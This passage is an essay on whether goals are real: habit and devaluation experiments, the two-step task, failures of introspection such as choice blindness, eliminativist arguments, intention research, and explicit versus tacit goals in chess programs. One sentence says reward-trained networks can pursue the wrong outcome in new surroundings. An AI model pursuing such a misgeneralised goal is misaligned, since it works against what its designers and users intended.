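Two of the other attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment. In the one in New York, people in the one-day group made 1,897 presses on average during training, and those in the three-day group made 8,642. Between the end of training and the test, their rates of pressing changed as follows, in presses per second:

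| Practice | For the snack they still wanted | For the snack they had eaten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| Three days | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |

If anything, the people with more practice took more account of the change in value, though the difference between the groups was not significant. The failures make it risky to assume that a practised action in the laboratory is a habit. They don't show that people have no habits, because three days of pressing keys may be too little practice to compare with years of filling a kettle.

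A different test measures whether people still notice that an action produces its outcome. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People trained for three days cut back their pressing as much as people with less training. Together, the two tests cover both parts of what we normally mean by acting for a goal, which Hommel (2021) describes in *GOALIATH* as a belief that the action leads to the outcome and a desire for that outcome.

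### Pressing on for other reasons

If someone presses less after devaluation, the outcome's new value must have affected her choice. If she keeps pressing, she may be acting out of habit, or she may still want the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In the New York experiment, people on average wanted the snack less after eating it, but they ate between about 2 and 144 grams, so devaluation may have worked better for some than for others.

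*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets and sugar solution while hungry and then became thirsty. The change affected their pressing only if they had already tasted the rewards while thirsty. A rat without this experience may still be planning, but with an outdated idea of what each reward is worth, so researchers could mistake its planning for habit. Daw and colleagues instead propose that tasting the rewards reduces the planning system's uncertainty, which allows it to take over from the habit system. They predict that rats with a damaged habit system would adjust their pressing without first tasting the rewards while thirsty, so an experiment could decide between the two explanations.

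Hommel rejects the division into two systems. In his theory, people store actions together with their remembered effects and select the action that best meets several criteria at once, which can include hunger and an experimenter's instructions. If he is right, a volunteer who has had enough corn snacks might go on pressing because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Her pressing would then serve a goal, but not the one the experiment was testing.

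People may also have habits but restrain them. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* describes an attempt to leave them too little time to do so. People had to respond at the third of three tones, and the picture they were responding to could appear anywhere from 1.2 seconds before that tone to the moment it sounded. This devaluation test gave different results from a test in which people had to give new responses to familiar pictures. So the choice of test can affect whether researchers find a habit, even under time pressure.

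*Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate about whether habits are insensitive to value by nature or only when the brain fails to control them. If the brain can hold back a habit once its reward has lost its value, a devaluation test could miss a strong habit. People did slip in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, responding for a worthless outcome on about 10 per cent of trials, but they also made errors on about 7 per cent of trials with an outcome that still had value.

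### Choosing twice for one reward

Many studies of people use the two-step task instead, which can test for planning on every trial. *Active inference and the two-step task* describes the original version. A person first chooses left or right. Left leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. On either screen she makes another choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift during the task, so she has to keep learning.

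Suppose every option has a value of 0.5. She chooses left, reaches blue through the unlikely transition and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free system raises the value of left to 0.6 and chooses left again. A planner raises the value of reaching blue to 0.6. Left is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The planner switches to right because right is more likely to lead to blue. Researchers therefore measure how often people repeat their first choice after an unlikely transition led to a reward.

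This measure doesn't always distinguish the two computations. Simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based". For example, someone could learn through practice to choose right whenever blue has just brought a reward. She would make the same choice as the planner in the example above, but by following a stored rule rather than predicting where right leads.

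The opposite mistake may also be possible. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers whether apparently model-free choices could come from people treating a series of actions as one unit. A person who repeats "left, then the upper option" as a whole because it was just rewarded may seem to be ignoring how the screens are connected. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* adds that changing the task's structure changes what each computation predicts, so the same pattern of choices can mean different things in different versions of the task.

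A devaluation test is harder to pass with a stored rule than the two-step task is, provided that the change in value is new to the animal. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had never pressed the lever while averse to its food, so they could not have learned a rule for that situation. People in the two-step task see the same kinds of transition repeatedly, which gives them a chance to learn one.

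### Whether a habit has a goal

One could object that the habitual rat has a goal. The value it has stored for pressing is high because pressing brought food. In stable conditions, acting on that value gets the food with less effort than planning. Daw and colleagues accordingly describe the habitual and planning systems as "pursuing identical rational ends".

Heyes and Dickinson answered a similar argument about evolution. They wrote that an animal's behaviour can be well adapted without being rational in the sense that matters for ascribing beliefs and desires, because that kind of rationality depends on the animal's own psychological processes. Evolution makes an animal's behaviour look rational in its natural surroundings whether or not it has intentions. So we can only tell whether it has them in situations where the usual connections between actions and outcomes no longer hold.

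Their example is a pigeon that pecks at a visual signal because food has always followed it. The experimenters then change the arrangement so that pecking cancels the food. The pigeon gets nothing and eventually stops pecking, and the food returns. The signal predicts food again, so the pigeon resumes pecking and loses the food. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been pecking to get food, the food it received for not pecking should have encouraged it to hold back.

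The pigeon pecks in response to a signal, which differs from pressing a lever out of habit, but the reply applies to both. Past rewards explain how the rat acquired its habit, and during training we can fairly summarize its behavior by saying that it presses to get food. We can therefore credit the habit with a tacit goal as long as the food remains worth having. Once the food has made the rat ill, the old rewards still explain why it presses, but it no longer wants the food. Similarly, networks that learn from reward can pursue the wrong outcome in new surroundings.

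## A person explaining their own action

Psychologists have to spoil a rat's food to find out whether it presses the lever because it wants the food. We can ask a person, but her answer may not settle the question. A woman who fills her kettle every morning will say that she wants tea, and she might say so even on a morning when she filled it out of habit. Her answer is a goal ascription like any other, except that it is about herself. She doesn't infer it from seeing the kettle in her hand, and it doesn't feel to her like a hypothesis.

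Some writers think a computational account of the mind could explain away this sense of having goals. They argue that people work out their own goals much as they work out other people's, and can be just as wrong. They start from experiments in which people sincerely explained their actions by citing reasons that had not caused them.

### Sincere explanations that are wrong

The most striking cases are people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, then receives only what appears to the right of the point they are looking at, and the right hemisphere only what appears to the left. In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient who saw a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then pointed to matching pictures.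 His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The hemisphere that produced this answer had no information about the snow, yet the patient didn't say that he was guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for what the person does. But a shovel was a sensible match for a snowy scene, so the patient's hand did move for a reason, even though he had no access to it. We also can't infer from this case how often other people make up explanations, because in an intact brain the information about the snow would have reached the hemisphere that controls speech.

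*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar effect in ordinary volunteers. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

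Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Including those they identified afterwards, once they knew about the trick, the total was no more than 26 per cent. The researchers call this failure choice blindness. People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, emotion and detail as choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their real choice, such as praising a smile while looking at a solemn face, so some trace of the original reasons could survive the switch.

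Johansson and colleagues did not conclude what causes choice blindness, but they were sure that most people would have caught the switches if they had been looking for them. Someone who points at one of two strangers also has little reason to remember which one. But inattention is probably not the whole explanation. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss the switch when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

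*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Their 1977 article was famous but had not led to a research programme. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing what actually caused it. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right four times as often as the pair on the far left. The shoppers attributed their choices to qualities such as the fabric, and almost all denied that position could have mattered.

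In *The limits of introspection*, Alexander describes several more studies from Nisbett and Wilson's article. People in a 1931 experiment had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Few thought of swinging one like a pendulum until the experimenter brushed against a cord, apparently by accident. Most then found the solution within 45 seconds, but even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. In another study, people who had memorised word lists that included "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide as their favourite detergent. They said they liked the box, or that their mothers used Tide.

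Nisbett and Wilson also asked other people to guess which word lists would influence which answers. These guesses were unrelated to the real effects but matched what the participants had said about themselves. This is good evidence that the participants were guessing too, because anyone who could observe the causes of her own answer should have identified them more accurately than a stranger.

In one experiment, people who took a placebo that they expected to cause trembling and palpitations tolerated electric shocks four times as strong as other people did, but only three of the 12 thought that the pill had helped. A reader of Alexander's post, who complained that the statistics were unclear, suggested that the pill might have affected only those three, in which case the other nine were right that it hadn't helped them. To account for the whole difference, those three would have had to tolerate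 shocks about 13 times as strong as normal, which seems unlikely. But the objection is stronger when an effect is smaller, and Nisbett and Wilson relied on unpublished data for what these people said. Choice blindness experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter knows which face each person chose.

People don't expect to make such mistakes. When Johansson and colleagues described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to those who had missed every switch, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed. Nisbett and Wilson thought such confidence also needed explaining and, as *Awareness of Unawareness* (2011) recounts, held that people believe they have direct access to their own thinking.

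### Intentions produced by an electrode

Surgeons can also produce the feeling of an intention directly. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, placed electrodes on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres in 13 people who might need surgery for epilepsy. They stimulated the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. A weak current could give a patient an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same point could make that part move.

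*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget et al., 2009) reports on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left side made them want to move their lips and talk. The researchers asked a 76-year-old man whether he had moved. "No," he said, as quoted in Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*. "I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." When the researchers increased the current, patients believed they had moved, although the team detected no movement.

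The British Psychological Society reports that three of the patients received this parietal stimulation. The other four received stimulation further forward, in the premotor cortex, and moved without knowing it. So people can feel that they intend to move, or even that they have moved, without moving, and they can move without feeling either.

These findings come from very few people, and the feelings are hard to produce. When another team stimulated the supplementary motor area and nearby areas 452 times, only two of the stimulations produced an urge without movement. The feelings may also differ between brain areas. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts the parietal patients, who wanted to move, with patients who felt an urge they could not control after stimulation of the supplementary motor area. *Free will debates* also points out that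 nobody tested whether the patients could tell the feeling from an intention of their own.

Even if they couldn't, it wouldn't follow that ordinary intentions are illusions. Pressing on a closed eye can make someone see a patch of light, but this doesn't show that people never see real lights. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* concludes from the experiments by Fried and colleagues that the urge probably accompanies real preparation to move, since a stronger current at the same point turns the urge into a movement.

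The feeling of intending to move may also come too late to start the movement. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* cites recordings in which neurons in frontal areas signalled a coming intention up to 1.5 seconds before people felt it, although researchers dispute how accurately people can time such feelings. Even if the timing is right, the volunteers had already agreed to move at a moment of their choice. That earlier intention explains why they moved at all, and the recordings don't measure it.

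The electrode also produces only a very simple kind of intention. The desire to roll one's tongue serves no further goal, whereas someone who means to lift a cup may do so because she wants a drink, and will look for another cup if the first is dirty.

### A model of other people, turned inwards

Alexander built his argument about people on Nisbett and Wilson's findings. He began with the computer game Civilization IV. He predicts its moves by assuming that the program wants to win, as people do with a chess program. Similarly, we know almost nothing about a politician's neurons, but we can predict that he will try to get re-elected and will not bomb a friendly city. We ascribe goals to other people because the mechanism that produces their behaviour is too complicated to follow. One of Alexander's readers recognised this as Dennett's intentional stance.

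Alexander then argued that we infer our own goals with the same machinery we use to infer other people's. People can't observe the processes behind their own actions, and they explain those actions no better than outsiders do. If he is right, we should expect to make the same mistake about ourselves that people made about the blue-minimising robot, and to be baffled when we fail to pursue the goals we have ascribed to ourselves.

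In *Secrets of the eliminati*, Alexander applied this to preferences. If someone eats dinner at six every day, we can say that she prefers to eat at six, but he thinks this only classifies her behaviour and does not explain it. Almost everyone would run out of a burning building, but few people pay to have their bodies frozen in the hope that a future doctor will revive them. Alexander suggests that there are only different behaviours in different situations, and that people guess at their own attitude to death from these behaviours. We could instead argue that those who run must be lying when they say they accept death, or that those who refuse to be frozen can't really mind burning, but both arguments assume that a person has a single level of dislike for death that guides all her decisions.

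This explains inconsistent behaviour well, but it does not show that the behaviour has no goals. Someone running out of a burning building may be trying to reach the exit, whatever she thinks about death in general. She may also be reluctant to be frozen because she doubts it would work.

Alexander distinguishes an urge from something closer to a genuine preference, since only the second steers a person towards the same outcome in different situations. In his example of an urge, a man on a diet wants to eat the cookie in front of him. He would gladly press a button that took the urge away, and if the cookie were not there, he would feel no urge to press a button that teleported one into his stomach. His example of the second kind is a boy who wants to be an astronaut. The boy would press a button that made him one, but he would refuse to press a button that removed the wish, because then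 he would never become an astronaut. He would also be angry later if someone distracted him until he missed the application deadline.

The button test is useful, but nobody has run it, so each verdict is a prediction about what someone would do in an unfamiliar situation. Nisbett and Wilson found that people predict their own reactions badly. A reader also objected that the boy's anger proves little, because a machine devoted to making paperclips would not be angry if a supernova destroyed some of its factories. The distinction may also be one of degree, since a man who drives across town at midnight to buy cookies has an urge that persists without a cookie in front of him. But if the distinction holds at all, some of what people call wanting differs from the blue-minimising robot's tendencies, and we can't dismiss every human goal for the reason we dismiss the robot's.

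### Actions that only look goal-directed

In *Illusions of Intentionality*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2025) makes the more limited claim that people explain a great many actions by beliefs and desires that played no part in them. He does not deny that other actions result from reasons. In his view, a faculty for interpreting behaviour automatically supplies intentional explanations for other people's actions and our own.

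Carruthers's first example is a man who grinds coffee every morning out of habit. Entering the kitchen sets off the whole sequence, but if anyone asks, the man will say he wanted coffee and had to grind the beans first. Carruthers says this explanation is false, because the man had no goal of making coffee in mind, even unconsciously. People notice such habits only when they go wrong, as when someone goes to the bathroom for nail scissors in the afternoon and finds himself brushing his teeth.

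His next example is a tennis player returning a 125-mile-per-hour serve, which reaches the player in about half a second. An image on the retina takes almost that long to reach consciousness, so the player must choose a forehand or a backhand before he is aware of where the ball is going. If he says afterwards that he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to hit it across the court, he is wrong about when he saw it and about having decided.

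Carruthers also thinks strong emotions can cause actions without a goal. When a bear steps out from behind a bush, a hiker unconsciously registers the danger, which raises his heart rate, makes the experience unpleasant and produces an urge to retreat. The urge may make him run before he can stop himself. He will later say he was desperate to get to safety, but Carruthers holds that no such desire guided him.

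Carruthers is right that these explanations are often inaccurate, but his examples do not all support the same conclusion. The man with the coffee grinder is like a rat that presses a lever out of habit, and an experimenter could check whether he would still grind the beans if he stopped liking coffee. The tennis player did not consciously choose his stroke, but he moves his racket to meet the ball and wouldn't swing if he didn't want the point. He is therefore right that he was trying to win it, even though he is wrong about how he chose the stroke.

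The hiker is harder to classify. If he ran straight into a fence he could see, we would have reason to call his running an automatic response, whereas if he ran around it to a car, he would be choosing a route by where it led. Carruthers infers from the speed and strength of the urge that the hiker had no goal, but we can't tell from these how he would respond to an obstacle. People may well start running automatically and then choose where to go.

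### Made-up reasons that people go on to use

An invented reason can also become a real one. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defines rationalisation as performing an action and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. He finds it easy to see why people would do this to look good, but harder to see why they would come to believe the reasons they made up.

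In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more, and likewise for Thailand. Other experiments have found that people who choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, are more likely to choose the same one again. A slight preference that people already had could explain why they repeat a choice, but it can't explain the holiday result, because those choices were not really theirs.

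Cushman thinks that rationalisation extracts information from parts of the mind that don't reason. Suppose that a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that snakes can be dangerous. Afterwards, she explains that she recoiled because she believed the snake was dangerous. Her explanation is false, since she formed that belief only after recoiling, but the belief that snakes can be dangerous is true, and she can now use it to keep her children away from them. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A mother who follows the custom without knowing why may conclude that the seafood is dangerous and avoid giving it to her baby.

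The woman could have explained her reaction by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people avoid such conclusions through something like Bayesian inference, in which

P(belief | recoiling) ∝ P(recoiling | belief) × P(belief).

The first term on the right is the probability that she would recoil if she held the belief, and the second is how plausible the belief was beforehand. Suppose she had given dangerous bites a probability of one in ten and crossbows one in a million. Either belief would make her equally likely to recoil, so bites remain 100,000 times as probable as crossbows. Her recoil was instinctive, but the calculation treats it as a reasoned choice. The calculation still tends to give true beliefs because natural selection favoured ancestors who recoiled from real dangers.

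Critics have replied that even if rationalisation evolved because it was useful, it may not be useful in many of the situations that matter today. Others think it helps people mainly by making them more predictable to those they cooperate with. Either way, Cushman's account is a problem for anyone who infers from invented reasons that people have no goals. If the woman says she recoiled because she wanted to stay away from snakes, she is wrong about why she recoiled. But if she then adopts that desire and plans her walks to avoid long grass, it becomes an explicit goal and explains what she does next.

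### Whether the argument undermines itself

If goals are only a convenient way of modelling people, beliefs seem to be too, since both belong to the same model. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that he himself had been trying to find out the truth about the blue-minimising robot, which is a goal about beliefs, and that he could hardly have been doing that if he had no goals or beliefs. Another reader teased Alexander for writing that eliminativists want to prove something, and suggested he say instead that they take actions which typically tend to result in proofs.

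Churchland answered a version of this objection in 1981 by imagining someone who defends the old theory that living things contain a vital spirit. This person argues that if critics of the theory were right, they would have no vital spirit and would therefore be dead, and dead people can't make meaningful claims. The argument fails because it assumes the theory in dispute. According to Churchland, the critic of eliminativism makes the same mistake by assuming that nobody can assert anything without having a belief.

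This reply shows that eliminativism doesn't contradict itself. But biologists could drop the vital spirit because they had other ways to say what distinguishes a living body from a dead one. Eliminativists still need other ways to say what distinguishes finding evidence from making it up, or accepting a conclusion for good reasons from being hit on the head until one repeats it. They may eventually find them, but until then they have to use words such as "evidence" and "reason" to argue for their view, and their readers have to understand those words in the ordinary way.

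Alexander offered the beginnings of an alternative. He described a man who denies ghosts in the lecture hall but runs from a creaky staircase at midnight. A single setting for belief in ghosts would have to change between the two places. In Alexander's account, the man gets into the habit of denying ghosts because it makes him feel intelligent, and he runs because staying near the staircase frightens him. When a reader complained that eliminativism couldn't guide people's actions, Alexander replied that a theory can help by ruling out bad answers. His example was evolutionary psychology, which doesn't establish what is right but gives us reason to doubt that every mind has access to a universal moral law.

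Another reader proposed a fairer test. He predicts people fairly well by imagining that they have preferences, and he would stop doing so if eliminativists showed him a model that reliably predicted better. Rewards and punishments may well explain the man on the staircase better than a fixed belief does. But they would also have to explain why a woman who has booked a flight to Lisbon gets up at four on a particular Tuesday, when she has never been to Lisbon or got up at four before.

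### Intentions that change what people do

The experiments on mistaken explanations don't show that people lack goals. Shoppers who were wrong about why they chose the right-hand pair of stockings were still trying to choose the best pair, and they correctly said so. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Eric Schwitzgebel similarly separates not knowing why you chose a pair of socks from not knowing what you are experiencing now. He thinks people are bad at knowing either, but failing at one doesn't prove that they fail at the other. In the same way, people may know what they are trying to do without knowing what made them do it one way rather than another.

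The philosopher Michael Bratman has given the fullest account of what intentions add to beliefs and desires. As Pacherie explains in *Conscious Intentions*, Bratman thinks people form intentions because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do on different days. Someone who decides today to go shopping tomorrow normally stops deliberating about whether to go. She starts working out how to get there and rules out plans that would clash with the trip. If nothing unexpected happens, the intention controls what she does when the time comes.

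David Velleman objects that many intentions do not play the roles Bratman describes. People often act without an earlier plan. A voter may have good reason to start thinking about the candidates early, but gains nothing by making up her mind before she reaches the booth. Pacherie replies that intentions also help people monitor and control an action while it is under way. Bratman's account may not cover every intention, but it gives experimenters a testable description of what an intention about the future should do.

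Peter Gollwitzer studied simple plans that link a situation to an action, such as "If I finish breakfast, then I will take my tablet." In one experiment, he and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report about how they had spent Christmas Eve and send it in within two days. About 70 per cent of those who had first specified when and where they would write it met the deadline, compared with about a third of the others. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65), which means that the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one.

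That analysis concerns the effect of adding a plan to a goal. Also in 2006, Thomas Webb and Sheeran looked at the effect of the intention itself by combining 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions to do something. On average, intentions became stronger by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. The real change in behaviour may be smaller, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. The experimenters may also have changed other things besides people's intentions. But this is better evidence than a correlation between intentions and behaviour, because the experimenters changed the intentions and then observed the behaviour.

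An intention can also affect a movement triggered by an outside stimulus. Zschorlich and Köhling (2013), in *How Thoughts Give Rise to Action*, applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex that was just strong enough to activate the forearm muscles. When people strongly intended to move the wrist in one direction, the pulse moved it in that direction and with more force. When they had no intention, the pulse activated the muscles weakly and in no particular direction. The experiment shows that the state people report as an intention includes preparation for a specific movement, but it doesn't show that the conscious feeling made the difference.

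An eliminativist could describe Gollwitzer's results without mentioning goals. Repeating "If I finish breakfast, then I will take my tablet" might simply link the breakfast table to the tablet, much as reward links a lever to pressing it. Gollwitzer would partly agree, since he thinks such plans work by making the response more automatic. But the link exists only because people chose the plan, and they chose it because of what they wanted to achieve. The eliminativist's description also fits Bratman's shopper less well. If her car won't start, she looks up the bus, although nobody has trained her to respond that way. Some state in her must represent being at the shops and help her choose how to get there, and that state is an explicit goal, whatever we call it.

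### What "dissolve" can mean

The claim that computation dissolves our goals is ambiguous, as was Richard Rorty's view of sensations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Rorty seemed to say both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. James Cornman compared this view to saying that talk about Zeus's thunderbolts is really about electrical discharges. This could mean that Zeus's thunderbolts do not exist, or that they exist and are electricity. Someone who says that a goal is "just" a computation may likewise mean that there is no goal or that the goal is part of the computation.

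The evidence supports the claim that people sometimes name a goal that had nothing to do with what they did. This can happen with split-brain patients, choice blindness and habits. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that people have no goals. Changing people's intentions changes what they do, and people solving the Tower of Hanoi take time to form subgoals and can forget them.

It is quite possible that goals are real and consist entirely of computation. Alexander describes this as the reductionist's position, according to which a suitable AI's goals would turn out to be lines in its program. The experiments here are all compatible with this position but don't test it, because they show which reports are mistaken, not what a goal consists of. Better evidence for it comes from tasks in which researchers can say what a subgoal or an expected reward does in the computation.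 If the reductionist is right, the woman with the kettle has no reason to stop saying she wants tea, just as people had no reason to stop talking about rainbows when physics explained them.

The experiments do support the claim that the process that produces the feeling of having a goal can run without the goal. An electrode made the parietal patients want to move, and other people defended choices they had never made. But this only shows that the process can go wrong, not how often. To find out, researchers could make an outcome less valuable, as in the snack experiments, and then ask people why they had kept pressing the key. If those who pressed out of habit said they wanted the snack as readily as those who really did want it, people's sense of having a goal would be very weak evidence that they had one.

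## Programs and networks that play games

A programmer can read the instructions a chess program follows, which we can't do with a person, but it may still be unclear what goals the program has. In a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalled hearing the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because it let opponents predict that they could chase the rival's queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* treats the story as a widely cited objection to Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are representations in the head.

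### Choosing a move by minimax

Traditional chess programs choose their moves by a method called minimax. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each of them, and so on to a fixed depth. An evaluation function then scores every position at which the search stops, with higher scores for positions that are better for the program. Working backwards from these scores, the program assumes that the opponent will choose the lowest score available and that it will itself choose the highest. The value V of a position p is therefore:

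- the evaluation of p, if the search stops there
- the highest V among the positions one move later, if it is the program's turn
- the lowest V among the positions one move later, if it is the opponent's turn.

Suppose that the program plays White, and that each side has begun by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares. The evaluation function counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's pieces at the same rates. It adds 0.1 for every move that the program's own pieces could make, because mobile pieces tend to be useful. Giving checkmate scores 1,000 and suffering it scores −1,000. Here are three of the program's possible moves, with two replies to each:

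| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Material | Moves available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | Knight to c6 | 0 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Queen to h5 | Knight to f6 | 0 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Knight to f3 | Knight to c6 | 0 | 27 | 2.7 |
| Knight to f3 | Knight to f6 | 0 | 27 | 2.7 |
| Bishop to a6 | Knight to c6 | 0 | 31 | 3.1 |
| Bishop to a6 | Pawn takes bishop | −3 | 25 | −0.5 |

The lowest score is 3.9 after the queen move, 2.7 after the knight move and −0.5 after the bishop move, so the program brings out its queen. The queen can reach 13 squares from h5, compared with four from its starting square. The opponent's knight can attack the queen from f6, but this doesn't lower the score because the search stops before either side can capture anything.

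Winning is an explicit goal of this program, which tests for checkmate, records a score for it and uses that score to choose between moves. If someone swapped the signs of the two checkmate scores, the program would try to get itself mated. Its preference for early queen moves is tacit, because it accurately describes the scoring's effect in the opening but no state represents it. There is therefore no corresponding number to change. We could prevent the early queen moves by removing the bonus for mobility, but that would change many other moves as well.

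However, the goal of winning plays no part in selecting the queen move either, because no line in the search ends in checkmate. The program compares material and mobility, which the programmer included because they usually help to win. So in the opening, "it wants to win" is as much a summary as "it likes to get its queen out". The explicit goal determines the move only when the search reaches a checkmate.

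### Whether a desire needs a representation

Fodor held that a belief or desire causes behaviour only if the system contains a representation with the same content, a view he summarised as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He made an exception for beliefs that aren't currently causing anything. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but nothing in their heads has to represent this until the question comes up. The chess program's belief that it should get its queen out early is a harder case, because the program seems to act on it in game after game.

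Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a system uses from the rules it applies to them. A chess program must represent the board, but it doesn't have to represent every rule it follows. Some rules have to be built in, because a rule stored in memory has no effect until something reads it. The program never consults a rule about its queen, so Fodor's theory doesn't require it to contain one.

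This reply saves the theory, but it means the designer's complaint does not identify a real cause, however well it predicts the program's moves. Chandler (2000) explains the reasoning in *On Being Inexplicit* with Fodor's example of water. People once called all sorts of liquids water, and then chemists found that H₂O was what quenched their thirst. Fodor likewise expects science to find that explanations by belief and desire work because of internal representations, and that cases without such representations only resemble the real ones.

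Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, answered that nobody in the dispute doubted the usefulness of talking about beliefs and desires. But he couldn't find an argument in Fodor's book from this usefulness to distinct internal states. He still thought Fodor's theory worth trying as a bold simplification. Geneticists once learned a great deal by treating genes as expressions in a language written in DNA, even if classical genes turn out not to exist, strictly speaking.

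In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) agreed with Dennett that we can usefully describe a system by information it doesn't represent. But he thought we should say how that information gets into the system, and he described several ways a chess program could come to have the goal of bringing its queen out early. In the least interesting case, the program represents the queen only when it runs. It might follow a rule to set itself the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the program would explicitly represent the goal of bringing out the queen, even though the word "queen" doesn't appear in its code.

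In another case, the information is implicit in the order of the program's steps. Cummins compares this to a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, we know that the power supply is fine, even if the program hasn't recorded it. A chess program might likewise consider its lowest-rated pieces first and the queen only if no other move is good enough. The programmer intends this to hold the queen back. But if the test for a good move favours aggression, most opening moves fail it because it is hard to be aggressive that early, and the program reaches the queen too soon.

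The information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right" lead to a particular house without stating where it is, and they would lead somewhere else in another town. If a program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents might keep attacking its knights, and only its queen could protect them. Cummins remarks that early queen moves are then really the opponent's goal.

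Finally, even if the code contains an instruction to bring the queen out early, Cummins denies that the program believes it should. A belief can serve as a premise in reasoning, and evidence can change it. The program just carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. A separate system, the software that runs the program, reads the instruction.

The minimax program combines two of these cases. It carries out an instruction to reward mobility, and the rules of chess make the queen the most mobile piece. If the queen could move only one square at a time, the same code would not tend to bring it out early. Cummins's distinctions therefore matter for prediction as well as for philosophy. The designer's complaint fits both the program with poor tactics and the program with the explicit instruction until they play an opponent who never attacks the knights.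 Against that opponent, the first would keep its queen back, while the second would bring it out early as usual.

Chandler would call the liking for early queen moves a tacit desire instead of a belief. On his account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about, but no internal state has the function of producing the behaviour for that purpose. For example, a fungus that strangles roundworms would tacitly want to kill them. This account seems reasonable for the fungus but fits the chess program badly. Chandler assumes that the designers of Cummins's program meant it to bring out the queen early. Cummins imagined designers who were trying to prevent this, so the early queen moves would be a side effect by Chandler's own test.

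### A table that plays perfectly

When only a few pieces are left, a chess program can look up positions in an endgame tablebase instead of searching ahead. The tablebase lists each position with its result under perfect play. To build one, a computer first marks as lost every position in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks as won any position with a move to a lost one, and as lost any position from which every move gives the opponent a won one. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. It also records how many moves each win takes.

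To play from the tablebase, a program looks up the position after each of its legal moves and chooses the move after which the opponent loses soonest. Programmers have built tablebases for positions with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. If the position is drawn, no grandmaster can beat a program that uses one of these tablebases.

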